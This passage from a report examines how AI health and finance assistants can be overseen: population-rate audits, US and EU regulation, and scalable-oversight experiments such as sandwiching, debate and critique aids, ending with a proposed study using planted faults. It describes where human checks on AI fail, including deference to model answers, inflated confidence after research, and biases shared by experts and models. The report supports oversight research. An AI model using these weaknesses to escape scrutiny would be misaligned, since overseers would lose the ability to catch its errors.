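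If "poor" means the least fit fifth of people of the same age and sex, an assistant should rate about 20% of a representative group as poor. This comparison needs no fitness tests, but the assistant's users may not be representative. Watch owners may exercise more than average, while people who ask about their fitness may have a reason to worry.

Comparing the assistant's rate with the population's can miss a large bias. If 20% of the population is poor but only 10% of users are, an assistant that flags 20% of users will match the population rate even though at least half of its flags are wrong. An assistant can also flag the right number of people but choose the wrong ones. Adjusting for age, sex and income helps, but an overseer can't adjust for unrecorded factors such as worry.

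Comparing users with other wearable users is a partial solution. Lee and colleagues calculated reference percentiles for resting heart rate, steps, heart-rate variability, sleep duration and sleep efficiency from a larger group of real wearable users. If everyone's watch has the same error, the error doesn't affect a person's rank. But the rank shows only how the person compares with other users, so it doesn't reveal the average error.

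Changes over time are easier to interpret. If the share of users flagged as unfit rises from 20% to 30% in the week after a model update, the update is a much more likely cause than a sudden loss of fitness. Comparing results over time can reveal a new bias, but not one that was there from the start.

### Who could do this

| Overseer | Useful access | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every answer, device details, later records and a way to invite a random sample | Decides what to look for and what to publish |
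| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Has power only over some products |
| Outside researcher | Ordinary accounts, invented records and paid volunteers | Can't draw a random sample of users |
| Clinician | Laboratory results and medical histories | Sees few users, many of them ill or worried |

Developers can best run the calculation above, because only they have all 10,000 answers. Clinicians often have the ground truth for their own patients, but patients who show a doctor an alarming answer aren't a random sample of users.

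Outside researchers can recruit their own users. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) compare today's benchmarks to clinical trials and argue that AI also needs something like the monitoring that drugs get after release. Their project, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, plans to have large panels of participants use commercial AI systems on realistic tasks and describe what they did. To measure bias in health advice, such a panel would also need reference measurements.

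Privacy limits all of these overseers. Checking an answer against a laboratory result means linking the two to the same person, often months later. Kodathala and colleagues point out that US health privacy law mostly doesn't cover consumer wearable data, but Washington State requires consent to collect or share it, and a Federal Trade Commission rule treats an unauthorized disclosure by a health app as a breach. Overseers should ask for consent, but the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, which is the same problem as relying on volunteers.

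An outside overseer may not need to see anyone's records, though. Calculating the corrected rate of 17% requires only the four counts in the first table, the number of users and the share the assistant flagged. A developer could match the records internally and release those figures. This works less well for rare groups, where a count of one or two could identify someone. The overseer would also have to trust the developer's counts, although tamper-evident logs could help. Kodathala and colleagues' software writes a receipt each time it releases or refuses to release data and links each receipt to the one before, so an auditor could tell if someone had removed an inconvenient case.

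### What regulators require

The FDA doesn't require this kind of audit for wellness products. Its January 6 guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), says the agency doesn't intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are medical devices or whether they follow device rules, including the duty to report harm after release. Products that claim to measure aerobic fitness can qualify, so the assistant in the worked case could probably give 1,650 people a false warning without breaking any device rule that the FDA enforces.

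The FDA acknowledges in the guidance that exercise tracking can be inaccurate, but considers the risk low when a product makes no claims about disease. It also states that being covered by the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the guidance doesn't specifically address AI.

Under the exemption, a wellness product may suggest seeing a professional, but it can't name a disease, call a reading abnormal or recommend treatment. If it estimates a value that doctors also use, such as blood pressure, someone must have validated the estimate. The manufacturer's own testing can be enough, which is a weak safeguard, as Apple's low figure for its VO2 max bias showed. The new policy is looser than the FDA's earlier position, and the law firm Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* describes it as a step back from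 a July 2025 warning letter to WHOOP about a blood pressure feature.

The rules for medical advice are different, at least on paper. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month, exempts some software from the definition of a device if it makes recommendations to health professionals who can review the basis for each one. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition. Exempt software may analyze a single glucose result from a laboratory, which counts as medical information, but not a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which counts as a pattern.

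An assistant that reads a patient's laboratory results and recommends treatment therefore looks like a device. But the definition depends on the product's intended use, and the FDA, as a matter of policy, doesn't enforce its rules against some patient software. MedTech Dive reported in September that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. The agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, the kind that writes text or creates images.

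In January, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, explained the approach to Fox News, saying the agency wouldn't shut down a product like ChatGPT or Google over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). That is reasonable for a single error. A bias that affects thousands of people could be a major safety concern, but each case looks like a single inaccurate result until someone checks a sample.

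In the US, makers of regulated medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA after release. The EU's Medical Device Regulation goes further by requiring manufacturers to collect and analyze data on how their devices perform in use, but it doesn't cover general-purpose software or software for lifestyle and well-being. The EU's AI Act adds a duty to monitor high-risk AI systems, but that duty doesn't yet apply to AI in medical devices. Neither reports of harm nor users' complaints reveal a bias that nobody notices. None of these medical rules cover budgeting assistants.

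The FDA may eventually ask for more. In August it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Arnold & Porter, its ideas for monitoring after release include repeating benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of a device's output, and watching for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for better monitoring afterwards, who should do that monitoring, and whether independent testers could maintain the test data.

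These ideas suit generative AI better than testing everything in advance. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA's concern that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the traditional approach. A random sample of real use doesn't have to cover that range to give an unbiased error rate, although it will miss rare failures. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that the necessary sample sizes are an open question and that monitoring after release may require new legal powers. She adds that the FDA has previously offered to accept later data in place of earlier evidence, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

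*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), groups representing doctors and hospitals want safety and performance to be the responsibility of developers, who are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association opposed extending monitoring requirements to lower-risk tools, which it thinks would divert attention from tools used for diagnosis and treatment.

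In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington expects formal policy to take months or years and notes that the FDA hasn't settled which generative AI functions count as devices. A consumer assistant might therefore be exempt from the new rules too. If they did apply, reviewing clinicians would catch bad reasoning but not a biased watch reading, so some users in the sample would still need a treadmill test.

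## Can non-experts with AI help oversee the analysis?

Experts such as cardiologists and accountants can check only a small share of an assistant's answers. Most people who see the rest lack the training to judge them, but another AI tool might partly make up for that lack. A *sandwiching* experiment tests this kind of help by having non-experts oversee a model on a task where experts can later judge the result.

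### From a proposal to an experiment

The idea comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which used health advice as its main example. Cotra thought that GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, had probably learned enough about medicine to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but that it tended to imitate a random internet user instead. She asked how people who knew less than the model could get its best advice and know that they had it.

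Cotra suggested picking a task that the model does better than one group of people but worse than another, then helping the less skilled group match the more skilled group's judgments. For example, people who can't code could supervise a coding model. The help might include tools that explain technical terms, simpler explanations from the model, or splitting the problem among many people. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts must stay out of the process until the end, since a method that relies on their hints would fail where no experts exist.

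*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned this into an experimental design with three roles. Non-experts want a good result but lack some of the knowledge to get it. A model has most of that knowledge but doesn't use it reliably. Experts can judge the result. In the *inner loop*, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced it performs well, and the experts then check whether they are right. In the *outer loop*, the researchers revise the method of oversight and run the inner loop again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, without the experts' check.

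Bowman and colleagues' own experiment was simpler. They used published answer keys instead of experts, and the participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, a test that covers many school, university and professional subjects. Five others answered questions about 5,000-word stories, with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading the whole story. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and 100 without it.

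| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model clearly did better than people alone or the model alone. But the researchers had removed the strongest person from each group, because someone who didn't need the model's knowledge couldn't serve as a non-expert. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which an overseer of personal records usually can't get. On the exam questions, access to the model raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy. Combined votes with the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of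 the time.

### When people defer to the model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people who got the right answer had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6). They suggest that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. (Long conversations may also just be a sign of hard questions.)

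A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. If people either know an answer or guess among four options, an accuracy of 57.2% means they know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the model's answers to the other 57%, and those are also right 57.2% of the time, their accuracy would be 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. Their actual accuracy was 75.4%. On the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, but actual accuracy was 76.8%. Participants answering those questions could check the model's claims by asking for quotations and finding them in the text.

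People who accept every answer they can't judge will never catch the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions for their first study that few participants could answer alone, about medicine, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, first unaided and then after questioning GPT-3.5. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and its direct answers were right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it.

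Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. Given their 71% score, they must also have missed about 100 of the 576 questions that the model got right.

On average, participants multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, worked out the answer from separate facts, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model whose errors are consistent with each other. Many systematic errors in personal records are consistent in this way.

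Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, according to an unplanned analysis, but brought no significant benefit overall. It also worsened their Brier scores (0.376, compared with 0.329), probably because it made them less confident in a model that was usually right.

The second study gave people more time and let them search the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 answers written by GPT-4, three-quarters of which were correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. This group judged correctly 73% of the time and the other group 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help. The lists reduced people's trust in GPT-4's correct answers but not in its wrong ones.

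Doing research also made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues think that finding support for any claim in an answer may have raised people's confidence in its conclusion. The same could easily happen to someone who checks a heart grade against the watch's own readings.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They were right 73% of the time, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study. Ten is a small group, but the result suggests that an overseer should sometimes ask people for their own answers before showing them the assistant's.

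### Debates, critiques and small questions

In a *debate*, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with a single AI adviser that argues for an answer assigned at random, so the adviser is wrong about half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). People also changed from a right answer to a wrong one less often with debate than with a single adviser.

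The size of this advantage depends on how often the adviser is wrong. The study's results imply that people were right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If they reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37%, or about 79%, which is better than the 70% they achieved with debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. Debate could still help an overseer who mainly wants to find errors, since 70% is much better than the 37% people achieved when the adviser was wrong. But at 70% accuracy, people would also reject about 30% of the right answers.

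*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent human experiments. They tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 of 92 people), while a single adviser didn't help. The final debate figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is still compatible with guessing between two options.

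A confidence-weighted vote among several people who had seen the same debate was 65.3% accurate, while letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. Using weaker AI models as judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

None of these debates involved personal records, where both models would start from the same readings, errors included.

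There is less evidence for critiques, which point out possible faults in an answer. *ExCritique* (2026) describes a visual tool for finding problems in large sets of AI-written explanations. In a controlled study, people found more faulty explanations with it than with a baseline tool. A critique can also make people agree with each other without making their judgments correct. In a small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who worked from the same AI critique rated a research paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

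Another approach is to question the user before the model does the work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) broke the planning of a website into small decisions that a non-expert could make by choosing or ranking options. They measured how many of the user's requirements the final plan met. The largest gain was 54%, over ordinary conversation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, ordinary conversation did worse than asking Gemini for a plan without any conversation, and the gain over that plan was 19%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the equivalent gain was under 4%. Most of the users were simulated, and the only human test involved one person and ten websites.

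Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model could learn what users want, not whether users could find its errors, and they don't intend the method for safety-critical work. But small questions may suit personal records, because users know some facts that the records lack. A user needs no expertise to answer "Did you change watches in March?" or "Is this payment for your own credit card?", and the answer could expose a systematic error.

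### A study for personal records

None of these experiments separated random errors from systematic ones. A sandwiching study of personal records could do so as follows.

The researchers invent records for about 120 people, covering wearable, laboratory and bank data, and plant faults in many of them. The faults could include a change of watch, duplicate steps, a change of units for lipoprotein(a) and an unlinked credit card. They ask the assistant each question 20 times. An error counts as systematic if the assistant gives the same wrong answer in at least 18 runs and makes the same mistake for other people with that fault. A wrong answer that appears in fewer than five runs counts as random. The researchers leave out the cases in between.

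The participants are adults with no medical or financial training. Practice questions screen out people who already know too much, so the researchers don't have to remove anyone afterwards. Each participant gets a short biography of the person whose record they will oversee, including facts a real user would know, such as when they bought their watch. Without this biography, the study would underestimate what users can catch.

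Each participant then judges 16 answers, of which 12 are right, two contain a random error and two contain a systematic error. They know the assistant is usually right but not always. After reading an answer, they estimate the chance that it is right. They then question the assistant, decide whether to accept the answer, explain why, and give a second estimate. They don't learn the right answers until the study ends. The researchers save every conversation to see which errors disappear when a participant asks again.

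A quarter of the participants, chosen at random, have no aid beyond the conversation. The others each get one of three aids, and everyone has the same amount of time.

| Aid | What it provides | What it may catch | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | A model's list of possible faults in the answer | Slips in calculation, unsupported conclusions | A wrong rule that the critic also follows |
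| Data-quality report | Device changes, gaps, duplicates and unlinked accounts, found by tested code | Faults in merging the data | Faults that no check covers, poor interpretation |
| Second model | Another company's answer to the same question | Errors that differ between models | Errors that the models share |

The people who build the aids must not see the planted faults or the experts' judgments. The researchers also withhold one kind of fault until the final round. If an aid has improved only on the kinds of fault its builders have encountered, it will do poorly on the new kind.

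Suppose that people without an aid catch 40% of systematic errors, close to the 72 of 192 caught in the first study by Recchia and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%, each group must judge about 170 systematic errors, so it needs 85 people judging two each. Allowing for the similarity between one person's two judgments raises this to about 100 people per group, or 400 across four groups. Comparing three aids with the unaided group would take somewhat more people.

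Experts join only after the participants have finished. The experts are cardiologists for conclusions about heart data, laboratory physicians for test results, and accountants for money. Three experts independently rate each conclusion without knowing which aid the participant had. They decide whether the conclusion is reasonable and safe and, if the participant rejected an answer, whether the participant's reason identifies a real fault.

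The main results are the share of errors caught, the share of correct answers rejected, and the change in confidence. The researchers should report random and systematic errors separately.

| | No aid | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors caught | 50% | 75% |
| Systematic errors caught | 40% | 45% |
| Right answers rejected | 10% | 20% |

When both kinds of error are equally common, the critique raises the share of errors caught from 45% to 60%, but people would also catch more errors if they simply rejected more answers. People reject systematic errors 30 percentage points more often than right answers without an aid, and only 25 points more often with the critique, so they are slightly worse at telling the two apart when they use it. Errors would also be rarer in everyday use than in the study. If 1,000 answers contained 30 errors of each kind, people using the critique would catch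 about nine more errors and reject 94 more right answers.

A useful aid also lowers people's confidence in systematic errors and leaves their confidence in right answers about the same. If it raises their confidence in systematic errors, as happened with GPT-4's wrong answers, the aid does harm even if people accept and reject the same answers as before.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) sets out a similar plan for a study of people who report illegal online content. It makes separate predictions for right and wrong AI answers, and for different kinds of AI error. It also predicts that the more cautious kind of help will slow people down when the AI is right. A study of personal records should measure this slowdown too.

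### Can the experts be trusted?

Experts disagree, and they can share a bias. A physician who reviewed answers in the ChatGPT Health replication rejected the original doctors' view that the asthma case was an emergency. Random disagreement mostly makes an aid look less helpful than it is. If experts misjudge a tenth of good conclusions and a tenth of bad ones, a real benefit of 15 points will look like 12.

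A shared bias is more serious because it can make the critique seem to help when it doesn't. Suppose the cardiologists give too much weight to heart-rate variability, and the model that writes the critiques learned to do the same from medical texts. Participants who follow the critique will then get better ratings for worse conclusions. The planted faults provide some protection, since the researchers already know which answers are wrong. If an aid improves the experts' ratings of participants' conclusions but doesn't help participants catch planted faults, the experts may just like the critique's reasoning. Questions of pure judgment, such as whether a result deserves a follow-up test, have no such safeguard. The researchers should report how often the experts disagreed, and not treat the majority view as ground truth.

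Experts see the same flawed readings as everyone else. With invented records, the researchers can show experts the record, then reveal the true values. They can count the ratings that change to see how many errors the experts would have missed. If cardiologists miss most of the watch errors, lay users shouldn't be the final check for such errors. With real records, the study would need treadmill tests for some participants to get the true values. Accountants can check real records more easily, because they can ask for the missing card's statement.

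A study with planted faults tests only the faults that the researchers thought of. It can show that an aid helps with device changes and duplicate steps, but not that the aid helps with a bias nobody has suspected.

The hardest objection concerns questions that no expert can settle. Cotra argued that methods that work in a sandwiching experiment "stand a good chance of just continuing to work" once models overtake the experts, provided the methods work in several subjects and for people at several skill levels, without using the experts' knowledge. A commenter was less hopeful, pointing out that business owners have hired lawyers for centuries without finding a good way to get the contract an owner with legal expertise would get.

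Recchia and colleagues' results support the commenter's view, at least for simple methods. If people using a model did well on exam questions because they had knowledge the model lacked, their advantage will shrink as models improve. Personal records are a partial exception, because even a better model can't account for a user's new watch unless the record shows it or the user mentions it.

Researchers can test part of Cotra's argument by repeating the study with nurses and family doctors in place of the lay users. If the same aid brings lay users closer to nurses, nurses closer to family doctors, and family doctors closer to cardiologists, it might also help cardiologists with questions they can't answer now. Researchers should also repeat the study with each new generation of models to see whether the benefit lasts. But each comparison uses cardiologists' judgments as the standard. On a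 question such as how healthy someone's heart will be in thirty years, an aid could bring everyone into agreement with cardiologists who are wrong.
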